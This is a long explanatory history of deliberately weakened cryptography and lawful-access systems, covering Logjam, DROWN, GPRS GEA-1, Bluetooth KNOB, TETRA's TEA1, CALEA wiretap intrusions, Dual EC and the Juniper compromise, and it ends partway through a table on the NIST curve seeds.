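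The attack was practical because servers shared primes. Most of the work of solving a discrete logarithm depends only on the prime, so an attacker can do that part in advance. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues note that mathematicians knew this well but the people who built systems seemed to have forgotten it. The researchers computed for about a week on each of the most common 512-bit primes, partly using idle time on 2,000 to 3,000 processor cores. They could then find the secret for any single connection using one of those primes in about 70 seconds. Some browsers give up on a handshake after a minute, but the researchers found ways to keep other connections open long enough.

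Among the million most popular sites, 8.4% of those with secure connections supported the export version, or about 45,000 sites. Two primes covered 92% of them. One was the number that Apache's developers had added in 2005, which accounted for 82%, and the other had come with an Apache add-on since 1999. Because these primes were only 512 bits long, two weeks of preparation, one for each prime, threatened tens of thousands of sites. The remaining sites used 463 different primes, each of which would have required another week. Sharing a prime does no obvious harm if it is long enough, and standard primes save programmers from choosing bad ones.

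Logjam affected fewer web servers than FREAK, but breaking each connection took far less computation, and attackers could reuse their preparation for as long as servers kept the same prime. It also affected email, where nearly 15% of the servers that pass messages from one mail system to another supported the export version. After the researchers warned them, the makers of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Chrome began to raise the shortest prime their browsers would accept to 1,024 bits.

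### DROWN

DROWN threatened even people whose browsers had no bugs and refused every weak option. It used SSL 2.0, which Netscape had published in 1995 and replaced a year later because of its flaws. In 1996 the cryptographers David Wagner and Bruce Schneier wrote that their attacks on SSL 2.0 would be irrelevant in the long term, once servers stopped accepting it. In *DROWN*, Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues (2016) scanned about 35 million secure web servers and found that 17% still accepted it. Hardly any browser used SSL 2.0 by then, so server operators had little reason to think about it.

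A server that supported both the old and the new protocol usually used the same RSA key for both. An attacker could therefore record a modern connection, send altered copies of its encrypted secret to the server over SSL 2.0, and learn something about the secret from the server's replies. Daniel Bleichenbacher had published the basic idea in 1998, and engineers had responded with a countermeasure. When a server receives a badly formed message, it makes up a random key and continues as if the message were valid, so that its reply reveals nothing.

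Export mode defeated this countermeasure. Only 40 bits of an SSL 2.0 export key were secret, so an attacker could try every possibility to find the key the server had used for its reply, then work out whether the server had made up that key.

The attack took about as much computing as a thousand complete searches for a 40-bit key. Aviram and colleagues carried it out in under eight hours on rented Amazon machines, for $440, and in under 18 hours on 40 graphics cards worth about $18,000. It required about 40,000 connections to the server and revealed the contents of roughly one in a thousand connections that the attacker had recorded. Decrypting one connection could be enough, since it may contain a password or the cookie that keeps a user logged in. The victim's connection used full-strength encryption throughout, so in this basic form DROWN was not a downgrade attack.

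About 11.5 million secure web servers, 33% of the total, were vulnerable. Roughly half of these did not accept SSL 2.0 but shared a key with another machine that did, often a mail server. Users could not protect themselves, because the flaw was entirely in the servers.

Two bugs in OpenSSL, the encryption software on many of these servers, made the attack easier. Its developers had tried to turn SSL 2.0 off by default in 2010, but they left the code in place, and the first bug let outsiders select its export ciphers even where an operator had disabled them. The second bug dated from at least 1998. Export mode sends part of each key unencrypted, and OpenSSL wrongly accepted unencrypted key material in its full-strength modes too. This let an attacker skip the large computation and finish in under a minute on one ordinary computer. About 26% of secure web servers were vulnerable to this faster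 version. The developers had unknowingly removed the second bug in March 2015 while fixing something else.

### How quickly the weak options disappeared

Durumeric and colleagues scanned for export RSA every day after FREAK was announced, and Adrian gave figures for DROWN 25 days after it was announced. The table shows the share of secure web servers that were vulnerable.

| Group of servers | FREAK, March 3, 2015 | FREAK, March 10, 2015 | DROWN, March 1, 2016 | DROWN, March 26, 2016 |
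|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26.3% | 11.8% | 33% | 28% |
| With certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% | 22% | 16% |
| Top million sites | 9.6% | 8.5% | 25% | 15% |

After FREAK, the share of servers with trusted certificates that accepted export RSA fell steeply, probably mostly because of the content delivery networks, where a few companies could change the settings of many servers at once. The share hardly changed that week among the top million sites, which had far more separate operators. By late March 2016, 1.8% of servers with trusted certificates still accepted export RSA.

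DROWN was harder to fix because even after an operator corrected a web server's settings, any other machine with the same key could still put the server at risk. Progress was slowest among servers in general, many of which had certificates that browsers did not trust and may have received little attention.

Few websites are now vulnerable to DROWN. The security company Qualys surveyed 134,236 sites in May 2022 and found 250 that were vulnerable, about 0.2% (*Sunsetting DROWN Test*, 2024). That sample is much smaller than those of the 2016 scans, so the figures are not directly comparable. Some systems still support SSL 2.0, and DShield's *Changes in SSL and TLS support in 2024* predicted that some would continue to do so for the foreseeable future.

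### Whether anyone used the attacks

There is no documented case of criminals or spies using FREAK, Logjam or DROWN against a real victim. The researchers who disclosed DROWN said they had no reason to believe anyone had used it before the announcement. A year later, a student's account, *The SSL DROWN Attack* (2017), reported that nobody had yet discovered a case.

The lack of known cases is better evidence that attackers did not use DROWN than that they did not use FREAK or Logjam. DROWN requires tens of thousands of connections over a protocol that almost nobody uses, so an operator who keeps logs could notice them. FREAK and Logjam leave fewer signs, and the victim's browser shows a normal secure connection. However, both require control of part of the network between the victim and the site, which a government or the owner of a public wireless network might have but most criminals do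 not.

Adrian and colleagues also examined leaked NSA documents about reading the traffic of virtual private networks, which companies use to connect offices and remote staff. They concluded that the documents were consistent with the agency having broken Diffie-Hellman with widely used 1,024-bit primes, but that other explanations were possible. Even if the agency did so, that would not be an example of exploiting export-grade encryption, because 1,024-bit primes were twice as long as the export rules allowed.

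### How much the export rules were to blame

The short keys existed because of the export rules. In his talk, Adrian argued that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the rules before Netscape drafted SSL 3.0. The same is very likely true of Logjam. The signature would still have left out the type of connection, but servers would have had no export mode for an attacker to request. The rules contributed less to DROWN, because SSL 2.0 had other serious flaws and operators chose to share keys between machines. But without the 40-bit mode, the basic attack would have cost far more than $440.

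Servers and browsers still supported the short keys in 2015, although no law had required them for fifteen years and engineers could have removed them at any time. Aviram and colleagues observe that software makers put compatibility first and give it up only when someone demonstrates a practical attack. This policy is reasonable for each company, because removing an old option immediately annoys some customers and brings no visible benefit, but it kept the export modes in place until researchers found ways to exploit them. The repeal allowed companies to stop offering weak encryption but did not require anyone to remove it, and by then the weak modes were in standards, software packages and the settings of millions of servers. A strength limit that legislators write into a shared protocol will probably last much longer than the law.

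The web would have had serious security problems even without export rules. The tests that uncovered FREAK revealed flaws in six of eight TLS packages and led to ten practical attacks, most of which had nothing to do with those rules. One let an attacker impersonate any site to programs written in Java without breaking a key. Careless settings also produced short keys outside export mode. Adrian and colleagues found 2,631 servers with trusted certificates that used primes of 512 bits or fewer for ordinary connections. The FBI's main website used a 512-bit prime until April 2015 because that was OpenSSL's default.

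The researchers drew conclusions for the debate over police access to encrypted data, which had intensified again by 2015. Green wrote in Cryptography Engineering that encryption backdoors are never worth it. Adrian said that weakened encryption is not the same as a backdoor and is arguably less intrusive, though he thought its effects had still been devastating and opposed backdoors as well. The distinction matters because a modern access scheme could use full-length keys, so the cost of breaking a 512-bit key doesn't show how safe such a scheme would be. The second OpenSSL bug is more relevant. It affected full-strength ciphers and came from code that existed only because export mode handled keys unusually. An access scheme would also require extra code for handling keys, where programmers could make similar mistakes.

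## Weak ciphers inside phone and radio standards, 1990s to 2025

Anyone who read the standards could see that the export modes surviving on the web had weak keys of 40 or 512 bits, but three wireless standards from the 1990s had limits hidden from their users. The cipher for early mobile data took 64-bit keys, but an attacker had to search only the equivalent of 40 bits. Many police and industrial radios used a cipher with 80-bit keys, and there the search was only 32 bits. Bluetooth devices could agree on a one-byte key without their owners noticing.

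### GEA-1 and early mobile data

Many people first used the internet on a phone through GPRS, a data service that spread in the early 2000s. Anyone nearby with the right receiver can pick up the radio signal between a phone and a mast, so GPRS could encrypt it. A group of experts at the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), whose members include companies, governments and research bodies, designed the first cipher for this, GEA-1, in 1998. ETSI kept the design secret.

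*Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Beierle, Derbez and colleagues, 2021) quotes a report that ETSI published on the design process. The cipher had to take a 64-bit key, be "generally exportable taking into account current export restrictions", and be as strong as possible within those limits. The evaluators concluded that GEA-1 met the export requirement and gave adequate protection against eavesdropping. They did not state how strong a cipher the restrictions allowed.

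Beierle and colleagues obtained GEA-1 from an anonymous source and found that it gave only 40-bit security. The cipher mixes the key with some public values to make a 64-bit seed, then uses the seed to fill three registers of 31, 32 and 33 bits. The first and third registers hold 64 bits between them and should have nearly 2^64 possible combined starting states, but the internal connections the designers chose allow only 2^40. An attacker can try all of these and use a table prepared in advance to find the state of the remaining register. The search took 25 minutes on four server processors, and the result was enough to decrypt everything the phone had sent and received in that session.

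To find out whether this could be an accident, the researchers generated a million random pairs of registers with the same lengths and measured how many bits of security each pair lost. More than 99.8% lost fewer than five bits and the worst lost nine, while GEA-1's pair loses 24, so an accident is very unlikely. CASA (2021), the research cluster in Bochum to which several of the researchers belong, compared the odds of such a loss to getting six numbers right in the German lottery twice in a row, or about one in 200 trillion. A million trials cannot measure odds that small directly, so the comparison rests on extrapolation.

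Forty bits was also a threshold in French law. A 1998 decree let people use and import encryption without authorisation if an attacker could find the key in at most 2^40 trials. The match suggests a link, but this exemption did not cover supply or export. The decree also exempted civilian mobile phones without end-to-end encryption, apparently regardless of key length, although exporters of base stations still needed permission. The French threshold may therefore have guided the designers without strictly binding them.

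The cipher's successor, GEA-2, is better evidence that export rules were responsible. ETSI produced it about a year later, and the phone-security specialist Charles Brookson wrote in 2001 that looser export controls had allowed the improvement. Beierle and colleagues found no deliberate weakness in GEA-2. It still gave less security than a 64-bit key should, but their attack would have taken about four months on the same processors and required the attacker to know 1,600 bytes of the traffic beforehand.

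ETSI banned GEA-1 from new phones in 2013, two years after researchers reverse-engineered it and demonstrated an attack on stage. Beierle and colleagues later tested six phones released between 2016 and 2018, including two iPhones, and found that all six still supported it. In a survey of 100 network operators, none preferred GEA-1, but support in the phone could be enough for a downgrade attack. On some networks, an attacker with a fake base station could make a phone reuse an old key with GEA-1, recover the key, and decrypt an earlier session that had used a stronger cipher. In the early 2000s, most web traffic had no encryption of its own, so an eavesdropper who broke GEA-1 could read nearly everything. Most web traffic is now encrypted separately, so CASA considers the remaining danger small. Since January 2021, the industry's certification scheme has included tests that new phones do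 not support GEA-1.

### Bluetooth's one-byte keys

Bluetooth's specification was public, but its users were no better informed. Since the first version, two devices have negotiated the strength of their encryption key, from 1 to 16 bytes (8 to 128 bits). The specification gives two reasons for this, international encryption regulations and easier security upgrades.

*The KNOB is Broken* (Antonioli, Tippenhauer and Rasmussen, 2019) showed how a third party could exploit Bluetooth's negotiation of key length. One device proposes a length, and the other accepts it or proposes a shorter one. Nothing protects these messages, so an attacker between the devices can change a proposal of 16 bytes to one byte. The devices then use a key with only 256 possible values. The specification permitted keys this short even in Bluetooth's strongest security mode.

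The researchers tested 21 ordinary devices with more than 14 different Bluetooth chips. Every chip accepted a one-byte key except the one in Apple's AirPods, which required at least seven bytes. The researchers altered the messages inside one of the two devices instead of intercepting them over the air, so the results don't show how easily a stranger could carry out the attack in practice.

Nobody had taken responsibility for refusing short keys. The chips negotiated the key length and reported to the phone's or laptop's operating system only that encryption was on. The operating system could have requested the length, but the specification did not call for this, and none of the applications the researchers tested did so. Without interference, the devices always used 16-byte keys. Shorter keys did not make encryption any faster, so the researchers saw no reason to keep the negotiation.

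Antonioli and colleagues proposed requiring 16 bytes, or protecting the negotiation with the secret that paired devices already share. In 2019 the Bluetooth Special Interest Group, which maintains the standard, changed the specification to recommend a minimum of seven bytes. A seven-byte key is vastly harder to guess than a one-byte key, but it is only 56 bits, the length of a DES key. The researchers had already judged that length too short to prevent brute force when they found it in Apple's chip.

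The weakness had been in a public document for about 20 years. Publication allowed outsiders to check the design but did not ensure that anyone would. A 2017 NIST guide discussed the negotiation but treated it as a danger only if one of the two connected devices was malicious.

### TEA1 and the 32-bit key

TETRA is a radio standard that ETSI published in 1995. Police forces in most countries outside the United States use it, as do armies, airports, railways, and pipeline and electricity companies. For decades only manufacturers and a few others who signed strict confidentiality agreements could see its ciphers. In *All cops are broadcasting*, Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) extracted three of the four original ciphers from a Motorola radio that anyone could buy.

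The TEA1 cipher, which ETSI approved for general use worldwide, takes an 80-bit key and compresses it to 32 bits. The encryption then depends only on those 32 bits and on public information, so an attacker has about 280 trillion times fewer keys to try. Meijer and colleagues searched all the remaining keys in 52 seconds on one consumer graphics card. An attacker only has to listen to the traffic, and can also decrypt old recordings. The researchers recovered the full 80-bit key in another seven minutes of computing. That key works across the whole network, not just on one radio channel.

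There are now seven TETRA ciphers, including three that ETSI introduced in 2022. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*, by Alich, Askeland and colleagues, describes who each cipher is for and how much of its key an attacker has to search.

| Cipher | Intended users | Stated key | Bits to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEA1 | Commercial users worldwide | 80 | 32 |
| TEA2 | European police, emergency services and military | 80 | 80 |
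| TEA3 | Emergency services outside Europe | 80 | 80 |
| TEA4 | Commercial users; hardly used | 80 | 56 |
| TEA5 (2022) | As TEA2 | 192 | 192 |
| TEA6 (2022) | As TEA3 | 192 | 183 |
| TEA7 (2022) | As TEA1 and TEA4 | 192 | 56 |

Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, confirmed that export rules were the reason for TEA1's short key in Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*. He said that "if it had 80 bits of entropy, it wouldn't be exportable", meaning if all 80 bits of the key had counted. He said the committee would have preferred the strongest key possible. Some western European companies had applied to sell TEA3 abroad, been refused, and supplied TEA1 instead. His account is unusually direct evidence that a rule made a product weaker, though he was not involved in designing the cipher. Some of the designers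 worked for governments, and he said his committee learned of the shortened key only when it received the finished design.

Murgatroyd also thought that 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier. That is hard to believe, because the $400 circuit board that Blaze and colleagues described in 1996 would have found a 32-bit key in a little over a minute on average. Midnight Blue, the security firm where Meijer and colleagues work, answered the same argument by running its attack on a consumer laptop from 1998.

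### The dispute over the word "backdoor"

Midnight Blue calls the compression a backdoor because it has no purpose except to weaken the key. Murgatroyd told Zero Day that he would not use the word for a cipher that simply met export rules. He considers a backdoor to be something like a random number generator that is secretly not random.

Alich and colleagues consider it debatable whether TEA1 has a backdoor. The weakness is obvious to anyone who sees the design, and unlike the export edition of Lotus Notes, TEA1 has no special key that only a government holds. But an openly 32-bit key would have satisfied the export rules just as well. The rules therefore explain why TEA1 was weak, but not why it took an 80-bit key and secretly reduced it to 32 bits. Because users were not told of the reduction, TEA1 fits the critics' usual definition of a backdoor, even if its designers wanted only an export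 licence.

### What the secrecy did

Keeping the cipher secret prevented buyers from judging their risk. An electricity company could read that TEA1 had an 80-bit key, but not that the key had an effective length of only 32 bits. An ETSI spokeswoman said that the manufacturers knew this and could have advised their customers. Murgatroyd argued that having several ciphers to choose from should have made it clear that some were less secure than others. His interviewer replied that a salesperson would mention only the cipher a customer was allowed to buy, and he conceded the point. ETSI could have disclosed the effective key length without publishing the rest of the design.

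Some governments seem to have known about the weakness much earlier. Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) cites a leaked American diplomatic cable from 2006 about Italian TETRA radios for Iran. The cable described the radios' encryption as "less than 40-bits". Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum had also obtained TEA1 from an anonymous source and noticed the weakness, but did not intend to publish it. The secrecy therefore hid the weakness from customers better than from capable outsiders.

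The secrecy also delayed the discovery of flaws unrelated to export rules. Meijer and colleagues found that an attacker with a fake base station could trick a radio into encrypting two messages with the same stream of random-looking bits, which can reveal their contents. This flaw affects all the TETRA ciphers, including the strong ones, and the researchers could have found it from the public part of the standard. They suspect that the closed ciphers and hard-to-obtain equipment discouraged people from looking.

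Murgatroyd argued that TEA1 offered only a certain level of protection, and that users who needed more should add end-to-end encryption, as the British authorities did even with TEA2. He said governments had strongly recommended secrecy, and that obscurity was "also a way of maintaining security". He was right about TEA1 in a narrow sense, because with a 32-bit key, most of the cipher's protection came from attackers not knowing its design. Kerckhoffs had warned against depending on secrecy in this way.

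ETSI's *Technical Committee (TC) Terrestrial Trunked Radio and Critical Communications Evolution (TCCE) Activity Report 2023* notes that nobody had reported a successful attack on a working TETRA system since the early 1990s, and that the researchers had found no weakness in TEA2. Midnight Blue also has no hard evidence of attacks through these flaws, but eavesdropping on TEA1 would leave no evidence.

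The two sides also disagree about how much damage an attacker could do. Midnight Blue warns that an attacker could forge commands to open circuit breakers or change railway signals. Murgatroyd replied that this would require a false base station, which TETRA's authentication should prevent, but the researchers dispute that. The researchers advise users to treat TEA1 traffic as unencrypted. Repairing the cipher would make it incompatible with existing radios, and an operator who switches to another cipher has to update or replace every device, with no secure transition period.

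### Publication and the flaws of 2025

When Murgatroyd spoke to Zero Day in 2023, he expected the three new ciphers to stay secret like the old ones. That October, the operators, manufacturers and governments on his committee agreed unanimously to publish all seven. In announcing the decision, ETSI (2023) explained that secrecy had been common practice in the early 1990s, but that public scrutiny lets people find and fix flaws before a cipher is in wide use. The designs came out in 2024.

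Publication partly settled a suspicion about TEA3. The cipher contains an oddly built lookup table, and an unnamed cryptographer had told Zero Day that it "absolutely reeks of a deliberate backdoor" and predicted a published attack within a year. Alich and colleagues studied the whole cipher and found other strange and needlessly weak choices, but no practical way to break it. They also pointed out that TEA7, which ETSI had introduced only in 2022, cuts its 192-bit key to an effective 56 bits, which customers can now learn before they buy.

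End-to-end encryption, which both ETSI and the researchers had suggested as a remedy for TEA1, also had flaws. Meijer and colleagues had warned in 2023 that they could not vouch for it because the products were proprietary and very hard to obtain. They later examined one of these products and presented the results at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, according to The Hacker News' *Radio Encryption Flaws* (2025). The Stack counts six new vulnerabilities in TETRA, four of them critical. One lets an attacker insert false voice messages into an encrypted call without knowing the key.

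Another weakness resembles the one in TEA1. *Police and military radios found using easily cracked encryption keys* reports that some radios compress the 128-bit key of their end-to-end encryption to 56 bits. The shortened key probably affects only some users, but the researchers say that false messages are a danger to everyone who uses the scheme. TEA4 and TEA7 also have an effective key length of 56 bits, but that alone does not prove that export rules were the reason for the shortened key. Murgatroyd responded that the scheme is not an ETSI standard and that ETSI has no say in the choice of keys. However, ETSI had endorsed the scheme in 2023 to make up for the flaws in the radio ciphers, and *Encryption made for police and military radios may be easily cracked* suggests that more organisations may have adopted it as a result.

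## Wiretap systems and a suspect standard used by intruders, 1994 to 2026

In the early 1990s, American phone companies were moving to digital exchanges and mobile networks, and the FBI feared losing the ability to carry out court-approved wiretaps. An old exchange ran a pair of wires to each customer, and a technician could attach a recorder to them. A digital exchange is a computer, so someone has to write software to copy the call. Congress responded in 1994 with the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA). Like the Clipper chip, CALEA is an access mandate, but it gives the authorities access to the phone network rather than to encryption keys.

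### What CALEA requires

Under section 103 of the act, a carrier with a court order must be able to isolate one subscriber's calls and copy only those to the government as they happen. It must also supply data such as the numbers dialled, and deliver everything in a form that the government can send outside the carrier's premises. The customer should not notice the surveillance, and the carrier must keep it confidential and protect the privacy of communications that the order does not cover.

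Section 105, on security, requires a carrier to ensure that anyone who activates an interception "within its switching premises" has lawful authorisation, and that one of the carrier's own employees takes part. The police therefore can't switch on a tap by themselves. But in a digital exchange the employee takes part by entering a command, and an intruder who gains the employee's privileges can enter it too.

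Under the act, a carrier has to decrypt a customer's communications only if it provided the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. Customers can therefore encrypt their own calls, and carriers can sell encryption for which they hold no key. The act also does not let the police require a particular design or forbid a feature.

CALEA also requires equipment makers to supply the interception functions at a reasonable charge, so these functions became a normal part of their products. The act exempts "information services", including electronic messaging. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American carriers, extended the act to broadband providers and to internet phone services that connect to the ordinary phone network, according to the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025).

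Early signs suggested that the functions were hard to secure. The computer scientist Susan Landau has reported that the NSA tested CALEA-compliant exchanges before the Defense Department used them, and found security problems in every one. Her source was a former technical director at the agency, which has not published the results.

### The Athens wiretaps

In 2004 intruders broke into Vodafone Greece and used the wiretap functions in its mobile phone exchanges, made by the Swedish company Ericsson, to listen to the Greek government's calls. Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis reconstructed the case in *The Athens Affair* (2007).

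Ericsson's interception software had two parts. One ran inside the exchange and copied calls. The other was a management system that an operator's staff used to enter and track authorised taps. Vodafone had received the copying software in an upgrade in early 2003 but had not bought the management system. Its exchanges could tap calls, but the company had no normal way to order a tap and no list of authorised taps to check against the exchanges' activity.

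Around the time of the Athens Olympics in August 2004, the intruders added about 6,500 lines of code to the running exchanges. The code switched on the copying for about a hundred phone numbers, sent the copies to 14 prepaid mobile phones, and hid itself. The targets included the prime minister, several ministers, the mayor of Athens and an employee of the US embassy. Stronger mobile encryption would not have protected them, because it covers only the radio link and the exchange handles calls unencrypted.

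In January 2005, the intruders updated their code, which stopped some customers' text messages from arriving. Ericsson investigated the fault and found the code in March. Vodafone removed it within days, which alerted the intruders before anyone could trace the 14 phones. Greek investigators later suspected American intelligence, but no court has established who was responsible.

Greek law does not appear to have required these functions at the time. A 1994 law let the authorities lift the secrecy of communications in certain cases, but the decree setting out operators' technical duties dates from March 2005, the same month Ericsson found the code. Vodafone's exchanges had the functions because Ericsson sold similar software in many countries, some of which required them. Export-grade encryption had reached American customers in much the same way. Intruders skilled enough to rewrite an exchange's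 software might have managed without the built-in functions, but they would have had to write the software to copy calls themselves.

### Salt Typhoon

In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into American internet and phone companies. Microsoft calls the group Salt Typhoon. The FCC counts at least eight American victims, while The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks* reports at least nine, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. The intruders took records of whom people called, when, for how long and from where, and sometimes intercepted audio and texts. They reportedly focused on about 150 prominent people, including Donald Trump, JD Vance and members of Kamala Harris's staff.

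In October 2024 the Journal reported that the intruders had also reached the systems carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. On November 13 the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed part of this, saying the intruders had copied certain information that was subject to law enforcement requests under court orders. In December, according to NBC News, an FBI official told reporters that the intruders had accessed the carriers' CALEA systems, among other things, but would not say whether they had seen classified material.

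The privacy group EPIC went a little further in *FCC Initiates Rulemaking to Secure Government Wiretap System* (2025), describing the attacks as giving the hackers access to federal wiretap requests. That is plausible, but officials have not said publicly which requests the intruders copied. They also haven't explained how the intruders listened to live calls, or whether the intruders used the wiretap functions, as those in Athens had.

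Even a list of wiretap targets would help a foreign intelligence service check whether its agents were under FBI surveillance.

According to the FCC, the intruders exploited publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. They are not known to have got in through the wiretap systems. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a June 2022 report, commissioned by CISA, that warned attackers could readily compromise American networks "from anywhere in the world". The report identified SS7, an old protocol that phone networks use to exchange instructions, as one weakness. A former official told Gallagher that the hackers had used SS7 for some early reconnaissance, but that official and another said the hackers had not gained access through it.

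CISA withheld the report for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that earlier publication would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the intrusions. This is uncertain because Congress might not have acted, and the carriers had already left publicly known flaws open. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a House investigation found three Chinese state-owned carriers had kept equipment and network connections in the United States, and that one of their networks appeared on routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. Traffic can cross a network without its owner's involvement, so the routing alone does not implicate the carrier.

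CALEA is therefore responsible for at most part of the damage. Carriers keep call records for billing and other purposes, and the intruders could have stolen those without any wiretap law. Companies that carry out court orders also need some record of them, whether or not CALEA applies. In 2013 the Washington Post reported that Chinese hackers who had broken into Google a few years earlier had reached a database of surveillance orders, although CALEA does not require Google to build wiretap functions into its email. CALEA adds a standing ability to copy anyone's calls inside every carrier's network. If investigators establish that Salt Typhoon used this ability to listen to calls, the case against the law will be much stronger. Opponents of new lawful-access bills already cite the intrusion.

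### The dispute over the carriers' duties

On January 15, 2025, five days before the change of administration, the FCC ruled that section 105 requires carriers to protect their networks against unlawful interception by anyone. It reasoned that a carrier cannot ensure that all interceptions are authorised if outsiders can break in. It said carriers would probably fail to meet this requirement if they left known flaws unpatched or neglected basic measures such as changing default passwords and requiring a second proof of identity at login. The commission also proposed requiring companies to certify each year that they had a plan for managing security risks.

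In November 2025, a new FCC majority voted two to one to rescind the ruling and withdraw the proposed rules. It argued that section 105 covers only interceptions within a carrier's switching premises, while the ruling had covered the whole network. It also said courts generally limit "interception" to capturing communications as they travel, so the section does not reach stored information. It objected that the FCC could not enforce the act without first adopting rules, and that the ruling did not tell carriers which weaknesses to fix first. USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), which two other trade groups joined, called the ruling "prescriptive and counterproductive". By then, the carriers had promised to patch equipment faster, tighten access and share more threat information.

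In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, the dissenting commissioner reads section 105 as imposing a duty to secure the network. Gomez had proposed strengthening the ruling through public consultation, and objected that the majority had put nothing enforceable in its place. She wrote that the commission would not be dealing with Salt Typhoon "if voluntary cooperation were enough".

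The majority's reading fits the words "switching premises" better, but it leaves a gap in the law. Carriers have to build the ability to wiretap every customer, while the act's own security clause covers little more than how they turn wiretaps on. Separate FCC rules require carriers to keep secure records of wiretaps, but an intruder who enters through an ordinary office computer can reach the wiretap system from there, as noted in the January ruling. Biden administration officials said that basic precautions would have made the campaign "far riskier, harder and costlier for the Chinese".

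In September 2026, Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill to create voluntary security practices for carriers, with an optional certificate from an independent assessor. Cruz argued that rigid mandates quickly become outdated. No binding rule had yet replaced the ruling that the FCC rescinded.

### Dual EC and the hidden number

A government can also weaken encryption without passing a law. Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so programs make them with a random number generator. Anyone who can predict the generator's output can work out the keys, however long they are. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four approved generators, including Dual EC, which came from the NSA.

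Dual EC uses an elliptic curve, whose points can be combined by fixed rules. It is easy to multiply a point by a number but infeasible to recover the number from the result. The standard specified two points on the curve, *P* and *Q*, without showing how they were chosen. Anyone who had made one point by multiplying the other would know the number used. With it and a short stretch of output, they could work out the generator's internal state and predict everything it produced next. Nobody else could find the number or tell whether anyone had it.

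Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in 2007, without accusing the NSA of holding the number. In September 2013, news organisations reported on leaked documents about an NSA programme with a budget of $250 million a year. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (Bernstein and Lange, 2016) recounts that the programme's aims included inserting vulnerabilities into commercial systems and influencing standards, and that the reports gave Dual EC as an example. NIST advised against using the generator that month and later withdrew it.

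Many specialists now treat the matter as settled. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, states as fact that the NSA put a backdoor in Dual EC. The evidence that the NSA held the connecting number is strong but indirect. The agency has never published the number or said that it has one. In 2015 its director of research called its failure to drop support for the generator after 2007 "regrettable".

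Certification gave companies a reason to include Dual EC. US government agencies could buy only encryption products that had passed a federal test, and a product with an approved generator could pass. Companies could instead use any of the three other approved generators, which were much faster. The standard explained how to generate new points for Dual EC, which would have removed the danger, but a product that used Dual EC could be certified only with the published points.

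Money may have done more than certification to spread Dual EC. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the company RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual EC the default in RSA's widely used encryption software. RSA, which had set up the 1997 contest to break a 40-bit key, denied ever knowingly weakening a product.

No statute capped the strength of random number generators or required companies to use Dual EC. The NSA relied instead on its reputation, its role in drafting the standard and the government's buying power. Companies had no way of knowing what they were being asked to accept, whereas with export-grade encryption they at least knew that the key was short.

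### How someone took over Juniper's version

Juniper Networks sold firewalls that companies and governments used for virtual private networks. In 2008 the company added Dual EC to ScreenOS, the software on its NetScreen firewalls. It replaced NIST's *Q* with its own and said that it passed Dual EC's output through a second generator, which should have hidden the output an eavesdropper would need. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016), by Stephen Checkoway and colleagues, found that a programming error made the software skip the second generator, which exposed Dual EC's output.

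In 2012 someone who had gained access to Juniper's code replaced its point *Q* with a different one. The firewalls still worked normally, and Juniper shipped the altered version to customers for about three years. Whoever had made the new point could presumably calculate the keys and decrypt traffic they had recorded. Juniper announced in December 2015 that it had found unauthorised code, and later removed Dual EC. No public evidence shows whose traffic the intruders read.

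Juniper later told members of Congress that a national government was behind the change, but did not name the government. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that people involved in Juniper's investigation blamed a Chinese hacking group, and that the Pentagon had made some contracts depend on the use of Dual EC. That contract requirement would explain Juniper's choice better than certification does, because Juniper's certificate covered the second generator and not Dual EC.

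Juniper's intruder only had to replace one number in a design that already had room for a hidden one. This didn't require stealing anything from the NSA, whereas critics of key escrow had mostly warned that someone might steal the government's keys. With an ordinary generator, the intruder would have had to add a weakness of their own, which Juniper's engineers might have noticed sooner.

### The elliptic-curve seeds

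Dual EC also raised doubts about other numbers that the NSA had supplied. In 2000 NIST published a set of standard elliptic curves, which much of the web now uses to prove the identity of sites. For each curve, the NSA provided a number called a seed, without explanation. The designers put the seed through a hash function, which scrambles its input irreversibly, and used the result to define the curve. This made it infeasible to pick a weak curve and then find a seed to match. But someone who knew of a secret weakness could have tried many seeds and kept one that produced a weak curve.

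According to the usual story, Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, made the seeds from a joke sentence about giving him and a colleague a raise, then forgot the wording. Searchers tried many such sentences without success. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reported that one of the company's Claude AI models had instead traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator, started from the time on a computer's clock.

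Valsorda (2026) confirmed the result in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* by writing a program that produced the same seeds. He had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier. The generator produced one candidate after another, and the designers rejected those that did not give a valid curve.

| Curve | Clock reading (UTC) | Candidate used | Valid candidates skipped before it |
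|---|---|---|---|
| P-192 | May 18, 1997, 14:45:34 | 139th | 0 |
| P-521 | August 8, 1997, 01:12:04 | 1,136th | 0 |
| P-256 | August 16, 1997, 01:52:34 | 1,842nd | 1 |
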